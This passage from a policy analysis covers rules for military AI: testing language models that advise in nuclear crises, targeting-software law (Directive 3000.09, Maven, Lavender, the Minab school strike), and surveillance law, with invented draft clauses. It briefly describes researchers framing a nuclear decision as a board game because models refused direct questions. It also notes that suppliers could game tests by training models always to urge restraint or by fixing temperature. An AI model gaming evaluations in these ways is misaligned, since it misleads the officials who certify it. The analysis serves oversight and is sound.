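None of the exercises closely resembles staff work. An officer in a headquarters would more likely ask a model to summarise reports or draft options, and AI could enter the nuclear chain through these tasks well before the president decides. The studies did not test whether a model leaves a doubtful sensor reading out of a summary, or whether its advice changes a person's decision. Jensen and colleagues note that their format also leaves out common responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Touchent presented the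 decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly, so the models' behaviour in the game may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a real question.

These studies also cover older models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 when Jensen and colleagues published their results on GPT-5.2, and none of the studies covers the newer model. Developers may since have fixed some of the problems and introduced others.

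The hardest part of testing these models is that nobody has a set of correct answers to compare theirs with. A nuclear threat might start a war or prevent one, and specialists disagree about which is more likely in a given case. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, partly because this disagreement meant they would have needed a wide range of people. Without those answers, we can't tell whether recommending a nuclear threat 15% of the time is reckless or ordinary.

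### A draft test requirement

The clauses below are an invented example. They would apply to any AI system that recommends, ranks or drafts responses to an armed crisis.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Testers shall examine the system as staff will use it, with the same instructions, settings, documents and tools." | Fewer than 50 extra words more than halved escalation in one model |
| "Testers shall run each scenario at least 300 times, in several wordings and with any options in random order." | Models often contradict themselves when asked again |
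| "Testers shall repeat each scenario with different countries in each role, and specialists shall explain in writing any large difference in the advice." | The country changes the advice, sometimes for good reasons |
| "Testers shall run each scenario with and without a deadline, changing nothing else." | Payne's deadlines came with different stories |
| "Each scenario shall leave the system free to recommend a concession, a delay or a request for more information." | Fixed options and scoring can hide restraint |
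| "Testers shall use every language in which the system will work." | Launch rates changed with the language of reasoning |
| "Experienced officers shall answer the same scenarios without seeing the system's answers." | Without them there is nothing to compare the system with |
| "The agency shall repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its settings change." | Earlier results may no longer apply |

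The figure of 300 is based on the chance of missing a rare recommendation. If a system recommends a nuclear strike with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no such recommendation in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers would miss a 10% tendency 59% of the time with five runs, but would miss even a 1% tendency only about 5% of the time with 300. Running 76 scenarios 300 times each, for three countries, with and without a deadline, requires about 137,000 answers, less than half the number that Jensen and colleagues collected.

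Tests need several wordings of each prompt because a supplier could otherwise make the system look consistent by setting its temperature to zero. The system would then give nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, but might still give the opposite advice if the wording changed slightly.

Retesting should be practical, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before using it. Most runs need no human present, although officers would have to answer any new scenarios. The agency should write its own scenarios and keep them secret. Jensen and colleagues published theirs, which lets other researchers check the work, but developers may then train future models on them.

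### Where a pass mark would be arbitrary

The rule could fail any model that recommends a nuclear threat or nuclear use in more than 10% of its escalation answers. On the figures from Jensen and colleagues, Claude, ERNIE and Llama would pass and the other five models would fail. The evidence gives no reason to prefer a 10% limit to 5% or 20%. The rate also depends on the scenarios, so an agency could help a model pass by adding a few mild ones. A supplier could pass any such test by training its model to always recommend restraint, but that would be bad advice whenever a credible threat would have stopped an attack.

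A minimum score for consistency is easier to defend, because the order in which options are listed should never affect the advice. But Jensen and colleagues do not say how much consistency is enough, and no study has shown that 95% agreement is safe where 90% is not. Differences between countries are an even worse basis for a pass mark, because nobody knows how large they should be.

A legislature could instead name some answers that disqualify a system outright, such as recommending a nuclear strike based on a single unconfirmed warning. Elected officials can reasonably make that choice, but the rule still implicitly tolerates some rate of failure, which depends on the length of the test. If a system gives no disqualifying answers in 300 runs, that shows only that its rate of giving them is probably below 1%, and a longer test might still produce one.

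A more honest rule would require the full test results without setting a pass mark, and would make a named senior official explain in writing why the results justify the proposed use. A drafter can avoid the need for a pass mark on nuclear advice by barring language models from recommending the use of nuclear weapons at all. Models that often contradict themselves on the same question are not reliable enough for that role. The test would then apply to other advice, such as on conventional forces, sanctions and negotiations, where there is more likely to be time to correct a bad recommendation.

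## Writing a rule for targeting

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets in conventional war, where mistakes can happen every day. The law is also more detailed there than in nuclear command. The law of armed conflict sets conditions for every attack, whatever equipment the attacker uses, but the governments that wrote it assumed that people would do the looking, checking and weighing. A new rule mainly has to cover the steps where software now does part of that work.

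### From finding a target to striking it

The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. If they are in doubt about a building such as a school, they must treat it as civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose a weapon and a time that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military.

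American forces break an attack into six steps.

| Step | What AI can do | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Flag vehicles in video; score people by how suspicious they look | Distinction: a reason to think the target is military |
| Fix its position and identity | Compare several sources | Precaution: every feasible check |
| Track it | Follow a car through traffic | Distinction: stop if a fighter surrenders or a building changes use |
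| Target: choose a weapon and approve the strike | Rank weapons; estimate how many people are nearby | Proportionality, and precaution in the choice of weapon and time |
| Engage | Guide the weapon, or fire it | Precaution: cancel if the facts change |
| Assess the damage | Compare images from before and after | A duty to look into possible war crimes |

Software can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but the law leaves the commander to judge whether that number is excessive. The time between steps also varies. A drone crew may get from finding a rocket launcher to striking it in minutes, so the main danger is a hurried check. Planners may find and fix a headquarters years before a war and strike it on the first day, in which case the main danger is an out-of-date record.

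### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its basic requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this about the 2012 version, and the phrase "in the loop" is missing from the 2023 text as well. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive as showing that "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Units may keep an operator in the loop in practice, but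 they would not violate the directive if they didn't.

Other governments use equally flexible words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists "appropriate human oversight" as Britain's wording and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's, while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in 2025. "Appropriate" is useful because it can mean less supervision for a missile interceptor than for an attack on a house, but it gives officials no minimum standard to apply when they review a weapon. A drafter can keep the word and add minimum requirements for particular kinds of attack.

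Some of the directive's other requirements are more exact. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's display and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

A new autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

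The Department of Defense exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again firing only at objects;
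- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers.

Human Rights Watch (2023) wants Congress to go beyond the existing review and prohibit some autonomous weapons by law. The review's written requirements are demanding, but they cover only weapons that can act without further human input.

### Software that only proposes targets

Suppose Maven draws a box around a building and ranks three aircraft that could bomb it, and an officer orders the strike. This software could avoid the directive's senior review in two ways. First, the directive doesn't apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", and a program that displays suggestions on a screen doesn't look like a weapon. Second, even if Maven counted as a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous because an officer selected the target, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review.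 A lawyer could still argue that Maven is part of a weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary includes a weapon's related equipment, and the directive's testing requirements would then apply.

The directive's wording adds to the problem because it arguably doesn't cover mistakes about what a target is. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets". An officer who approves a strike on a school, believing it is a barracks, does intend to hit that building.

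A separate clause on software that recommends targets would be simpler than revising the definitions of weapons, because it would apply whether or not that software is a weapon. CSIS proposes widening the definition of a weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions. Widening the definition would have a limited effect, because Maven would still not count as autonomous while a person approves each strike.

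For now, much of this software is covered by non-binding guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. Four officials reported that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO's review director pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than an instruction. The office that teaches staff about them had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

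### The missing update

NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. By early December no new version had been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it changes. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been setting up the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will supply such weapons. An internal memo of 30 November sets out plans for the command to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

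People who know the directive well disagree about how worrying a rewrite would be. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that less testing could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then refuse to host American forces. His office published his questions (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026), one of which, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), was about the risks of using targets that decision-support software recommends. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he wants Congress to put into law the human role in decisions about using force.

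In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to strike. The manual is not classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

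The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. But officers train and plan by doctrine, so a change like this could move the human from in the loop to on the loop even if the directive stays the same. International talks don't provide a safeguard either, since American and Russian delegates had a human check on AI-selected targets removed from the UN draft. A statute should therefore cover the practice itself, whatever document describes it.

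### What the Senate provisions would add

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would keep the directive's central phrase and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That wording is close to the title of a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The table compares the directive with the committee's text as the Arms Control Association describes it.

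| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Operators can switch functions on and off | Operators can supervise the system, and intervene or end its operation |
| Fail-safes | A weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or ask | A fail-safe must enable manual control |
| Target records | Staff must be able to audit the system's data sources | The system must keep its target-selection data and logic |
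| Realistic testing | The armed services test; the operational test office sets standards and checks some programmes | The operational test office must ensure that all covered systems work in realistic conditions |
| Incidents | No central collection | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

Target records are the most valuable addition. An investigator who can see which image the software relied on, how old it was and what the officer saw on the screen can much more easily tell a software fault from a careless approval. Records of near misses matter too, because near misses are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults.

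The fail-safe provision needs more work. A drone under heavy jamming can't receive commands, so the operator can't take manual control when it's most needed. The law should state what the weapon must do when it loses contact, such as return, land or attack only a target that a person has already selected.

The committee based its text on a bill by Coons and Reed. That bill comes closer than the directive to covering Maven, because it requires a review of each "artificial intelligence capability" as well as each autonomous weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Pentagon had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes on Iran and would now need "some kind of governance around those too".

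But the drafters also copied the directive's exemption for "systems that are not weapon systems", which an official could use to remove targeting software from the law. The bill also treats an AI capability as high-risk only if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. A program that led to a strike on the wrong house might meet neither condition. Both problems are easy to fix, by ending the exemption for software that recommends targets and adding civilian deaths to the test for high-risk AI.

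Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too. These requirements would cover weapons that find and rank targets for an operator, but might not cover software that is separate from any weapon.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations about AI targeting come from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described two systems used by the Israeli army. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

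Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. After the check, the army approved Lavender's lists for wide use, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

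The army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently under the law. It has been more open about Gospel. On its website in 2023, it said Gospel uses AI to produce targets quickly, with the aim that a human analyst reaches the same conclusion as the machine.

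The officers' accounts agree in detail, but the officers are anonymous, and nobody outside the army has been able to examine Lavender or the sample. The *New York Times* later confirmed part of the story when it reported an October 2023 order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. People set that limit, and if the accounts are right, commanders also chose to act on the many names Lavender supplied despite a known error rate. A rule that covered only the software would not constrain either decision.

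### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven has the largest public record of any American system, but little of it concerns accuracy. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Developers have since had more than two years to improve the models. The Pentagon has not published comparable figures for the war with Iran.

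Anthropic's Claude was reportedly running in the system at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

The school in Minab stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV puts the number of children killed in the strike at about 120. According to NOTUS, the school was recorded as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon announced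 an investigation in the spring and had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Software can display an old record as designed and still make a strike on a school more likely, if nothing on the screen indicates that the record is old. Both sides also have reason to slant their accounts, since Palantir sells the product and officials who blame AI draw attention away from whoever ignored the warnings. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, there is good evidence that American forces struck the school in Minab by mistake, but only weak evidence about Maven's part in it.

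### Data, speed and software

A rule that prevents one kind of error may not prevent another. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In 2003, an American Patriot missile-defense battery mistook a British jet for an enemy missile and shot it down. Patriots later shot down an American jet too, and the two incidents killed three airmen. The Patriot is the kind of supervised defensive weapon that the directive now exempts from senior review.

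| Failure | Example | Would more review time help? | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the record is wrong or old | Belgrade, 1999; reportedly Minab | Only if reviewers get fresh information | Show the date of each source, and require a recent check |
| Speed: nobody has time to notice an error | The 20-second checks reported in Gaza | Yes | More reviewers or fewer targets |
| Software: the program misreads good data | Patriot, 2003 | Partly, if people can see the raw data | Testing in realistic conditions, and monitoring in service |

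The categories can overlap. An officer with three minutes is less likely to notice that an image is four years old, and more prone to automation bias. But an investigator should look at each category separately. If the Minab record was simply out of date, better image recognition would not have saved the school unless someone had run it on a new image.

AI may be particularly useful for catching outdated target data. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software could check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A program could do this overnight for every target on a list, which no human staff could manage.

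### How much time each target gets

Suppose that an armed force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that ten teams share the work of reviewing them, without breaks. The time for each target is

1,440 minutes × number of teams / number of targets,

or 14.4 minutes. If software proposes 5,000 targets and the number of teams stays the same, each gets under three minutes.

More targets mean more mistakes even if reviewers stay equally careful, and with less time for each target they will probably be less careful. Suppose that 2% of proposed targets are wrong, and that a team catches 80% of the errors when it spends 14.4 minutes on each target but only 40% when it spends three. With 1,000 targets at 14.4 minutes each, 20 are wrong and 4 get through. With 5,000 at three minutes each, 100 are wrong and 60 get through. Five times as many targets lead to fifteen times as many wrongful strikes. These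 error and detection rates are invented, but an armed force could measure its own in an exercise.

A legislature could respond with a cap on pace or with a minimum review time.

| Rule | Effect with ten teams | How a commander could strike more targets |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1,000 targets a day | 14.4 minutes each | None, however many reviewers there are |
| At least 30 minutes per target | No more than 480 targets a day | Add teams: 21 for 1,000 targets, 105 for 5,000 |

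Under the cap, a force that cuts its ten teams to five can still strike 1,000 targets, with only 7.2 minutes for each. A minimum review time prevents this by tying the number of strikes to the number of reviewers. Commanders will resist the minimum because it removes part of the staff savings that make the software attractive. A team can also wait out the minimum without looking at anything, so the rule allows time for careful review but can't guarantee it.

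The calculation also understates the time available to review targets that planners know about in advance. Ten teams that start 30 days before a war can spend more than seven hours on each of 1,000 targets. American planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in Iran this way, so the figure of 14.4 minutes shouldn't be taken as the time they spent on each target. But early review increases the risk of relying on outdated data. A check made a month before the strike can't reveal that people have since moved into a building, so a planned target needs a short second check just before the attack.

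Congress could require commanders to set a minimum review time for each class of target before an operation, assign enough reviewers to meet it, and record when they fell short. Writing a fixed number of minutes into the statute would be a mistake, because a bridge needs less checking than a house.

### The case against strict limits

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021 American drone crews followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. Having time and human judgement didn't prevent the mistake. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can compare more sources than a crew can. If it finds the right target more often, and helps commanders choose a smaller bomb or a time when fewer people are nearby, then a rule that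 slows its adoption will result in more civilian deaths.

Defence is the clearest case for letting a machine act before a person approves. A missile that crosses the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship at 850 metres a second arrives in 29 seconds. If 20 arrive together, an operator who must approve each shot has about a second and a half per missile. Drones are slower but come in much larger numbers. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, around 24 for every missile.

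Attackers also have reasons to want autonomy. Most drones need a continuous link to their operator, which jamming can cut. A Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone can also require three to six people, which limits how many drones an army can fly. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. The side that overcomes these limits would therefore gain a great deal. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones and that America can't match this by deliberating.

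Hegseth has turned the argument about delay into policy for defences against drones. Under his memo of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of getting the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Much of this is good administration. A deadline shortens the wait without abolishing the review, and a statute on targeting could set a similar deadline.

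These arguments are strong for some uses and weak for others. A ship under missile attack needs an exemption from prior approval, and both the directive and the Coons-Reed bill already allow for one. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, so a person often has time to approve fire against a whole group of them. A jammed attack drone can still hit a target that its operator selected earlier, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. The arguments give no reason why an office planning tomorrow's strikes on buildings can't spend half an hour on each.

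The evidence that automation protects civilians also comes mostly from defence. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and fires interceptors only at those heading for people or important sites. The army puts its success rate at about 90%. Outside analysts have questioned such figures, but the system has clearly saved lives. Its task is far easier than choosing whom to attack, because it targets rockets and doesn't have to tell civilians from fighters.

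No armed force has published a comparison showing that AI reduced civilian deaths in attacks. Such a study would have to report total deaths as well as deaths per strike. If software halved the deaths per strike but led to five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many civilians would die, unless the faster campaign ended the war sooner.

### Clauses for a targeting law

The following invented clauses would sit alongside the directive's review of autonomous weapons, which a statute could adopt largely as it stands.

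1. "This section applies to any software that identifies, ranks or recommends a person or object for attack, whether or not the software is part of a weapon system."
2. "The officer who approves an attack shall first see the sources that support it and the date of each. For a building, an officer shall confirm its present use from recent information."
3. "Before an operation, the commander shall set a minimum review time for each class of target and assign enough reviewers to meet it."
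4. "The system shall record the data it used, its recommendation, the name of the approving officer and the time that officer took."
5. "The operational test office shall measure how often the software is wrong in conditions like those of its use, and shall report the results to Congress."
6. "Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to a supervised weapon that defends people, vehicles or installations by firing at incoming missiles, drones or other munitions."

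Armed forces would probably object most to the second clause. "Recent" could mean hours for a house and months for a runway, and cloud or enemy air defences may prevent a new image. The clause therefore requires information rather than an image, so a phone intercept or a public map might be enough. If planners can find nothing recent about a building, they have a reason to doubt what it is, and the law already requires them to treat a building that might be a school as a school.

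Commanders may also want the exemption in the sixth clause to cover attacks on launchers before they fire. Such attacks can be as urgent as interception, but a launcher on the ground may be parked beside a clinic. A better solution is to let the commander set a very short minimum for that class of target, which keeps the strike within the record-keeping and testing rules.

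## Writing a rule for domestic surveillance

The law of armed conflict applies at the moment of attack, but American surveillance law applies mainly when the government obtains information, for example by tapping a phone or demanding a company's records. Surveillance law sets far fewer limits on what officials do with the information afterwards, which is where AI makes the most difference.

### Records that nobody had time to read

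A federal agency can lawfully hold millions of visa photographs, border-crossing records, public social media posts and purchased phone locations. An analyst could always look up one person, but no staff could read everyone's records. Software can now match these records by name, face or home address and summarise them for every person. The agency could use it to list, say, the residents of a town who went to two protests and an immigration lawyer last month, without collecting anything new.

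Guariglia (2026), of the digital-rights group EFF, argues that AI can turn such data into an "exceedingly intimate portrait" of someone's private life, and that the legal interpretations governing this are mostly classified. Toh warns that models misread context, especially in languages other than English, and could label the wrong people as threats.

The best-documented example of joined records comes from Xinjiang in western China. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and found that it fed a central system, which combined data on residents' phones, cars, movements and electricity use and flagged people for officers to investigate. People could become suspects for behaviour that was often legal, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

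### What US law allows

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge before a search. But under the third-party doctrine, which courts have applied since the 1970s, people who hand information to a company, such as a bank, usually lose this protection for it. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone-location records and a much larger one in June 2026.

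*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied locations without names, then, after two rounds of narrowing, named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that getting this data was a search, even though the police had looked at only a couple of hours of Chatrie's movements and he had let Google record them. The majority held that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone.

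Google has since moved these records onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. But UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect precise locations.

| Information | Does a federal agency need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Phone locations it demands from a company | Generally yes, however short the period |
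| Phone locations it buys from a broker | Unsettled; agencies have bought them without one |
| Car movements from cameras that read number plates | Usually no; unsettled for long-term tracking |
| Public posts and photographs | No |
| Records that other agencies already hold | Usually no, though privacy laws limit sharing |
| Americans' messages collected while spying on foreigners | Usually no |

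The purchase of data is the largest gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) reports ICE's argument that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because brokers attach the locations to advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers. This distinction is weak because an agency can usually work out who owns a phone from where it is kept overnight. Laperruque and Ringrose also find it illogical that paying a company for data should remove a protection that applies when the government demands it. They are probably right, but the court in *Chatrie* did not rule on purchases, and a test case could take years. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would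 require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

The table's last row concerns section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law challenged in *Clapper*. It let intelligence agencies intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. When a target corresponded with someone in Chicago, the agencies also collected that person's messages to the target, and could usually search the collected messages later for that person's name without a warrant.

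Surveillance under Section 702 did not stop when the law expired on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they run out. In March, a special court reportedly renewed its approval for a year, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, agencies would generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

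The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches that use an American's name. A Senate bill would add that requirement, and a House bill would extend the law unchanged. Two Republican committee chairs have also asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case Congress does nothing.

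The warrant requirement should apply to any automated process that retrieves Americans' messages, whatever the analyst typed. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise every message that mentions a planned march. The answer may describe hundreds of Americans even though the analyst typed nobody's name.

### Why a ban on "unlawful" surveillance changes little

Suppose a Homeland Security office wants a list of the most active protesters in Portland. It could produce one in five steps.

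1. Buy the locations of phones near six protests.
2. Keep the phones that appear at three or more, and find where each spends the night.
3. Match those addresses with government records to get names.
4. Add each person's public posts.
5. Ask a language model to rank the people by how active they are.

A ban on unlawful surveillance, such as the one in NSPM-11, stops this only if some step is already illegal, and the office's lawyers could defend each step separately. Compiling a list of people because of their political views would violate the First Amendment, but the office could say it was looking for threats to federal agents. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars most federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. However, it protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement.

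Courts could decide that the five steps together amount to a search. In 2021 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly when it ruled against Baltimore's police, who had hired planes to photograph most of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each image showed people only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. If more courts do the same, the word "unlawful" will gradually cover more surveillance.

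That would take a long time, since seven years passed between the Virginia robbery and the Supreme Court's ruling. Somebody also has to find out about the surveillance before they can sue, and Laperruque and Ringrose note that agencies keep their use of purchased data secret. A legislature that wants to stop the Portland list should ban combining records to identify people who took part in a lawful protest.

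### The surveillance clauses in the 2026 bills

The bills that Democratic senators introduced in 2026 would apply to the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not to ICE, the FBI or the police.

Elissa Slotkin's bill bans the use of Pentagon AI for domestic mass surveillance, a use that Anthropic also refused to allow. A one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Sen. Slotkin, 2026), presents the ban as reinforcing existing legal protections, including freedom from tracking "based solely on" the exercise of free speech. Copying "solely" into a statute would be risky, because an agency could still track people for their speech if it had one other reason. The summary also doesn't define "mass surveillance."

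Adam Schiff's bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, is more detailed. It forbids any use of AI that breaks the law or poses an "unacceptable level of risk" to a person's civil liberty. It also bars the Pentagon from using AI for a list of specific things, whether they are "the intent, purpose, or outcome" of the use. Covering outcomes makes the rule much harder to evade than the contract terms OpenAI accepted, which rule out only intentional surveillance. According to the Miami Herald, the bill would prohibit AI surveillance of protest and limit purchases of Americans' data. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) understates what the bill does when it describes the aim as protection from "unlawful domestic surveillance".

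As worded, the Senate committee's draft defence bill appears to go further than either. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Read literally, that would stop a base from using AI to check visitors' faces at the gate, or investigators from using it to catch a spy on the Pentagon's staff. Officials would look for exceptions, which would determine what the ban achieved. That may be why the Arms Control Association finds the text less specific here than the other Democratic proposals, including the Kelly-Subramanyam bill that the committee partly adopted.

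Slotkin was encouraged that the committee's starting draft contained any limits on AI. She told NOTUS that this meant both parties agreed on them (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). But the parties can agree on broad wording more easily than on how to treat purchased data, and the details matter more in a surveillance rule.

Another provision worth copying comes from a June bill, described by MeriTalk, whose limits would also apply when the Pentagon gives logistical, intelligence or operational support to other federal agencies. Without such a clause, the armed forces could run an analysis for ICE that they are barred from running for themselves. Congress may soon examine civilian agencies too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have signalled they will investigate federal use of AI surveillance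 tools when they take over both houses in January.

### Scanning a crowd for wanted people

Live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. Suppose police scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to people on the list. The system detects 90% of them and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces

100 × 0.90 = 90 correct alerts, and 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

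Only about one alert in twelve is right. For half of them to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Police can keep the rate of false matches well below 0.1%. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses. At the recommended setting, it detected 89% of the people on the list. It falsely matched about 1 passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 people, but only 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000, because each face on the list is another chance of a mistake. In the example, the longer list would give about 167 false alerts and the shorter one about 17. Capping the length of the list therefore reduces false alerts, much as a better camera would.

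Results on the street have varied enormously.

| Deployment | Alerts | Confirmed correct | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, Champions League final, 2017 | 2,470 | 173 | 2,297 |
| London, six trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 8 | 14 |
| London, year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 10 |

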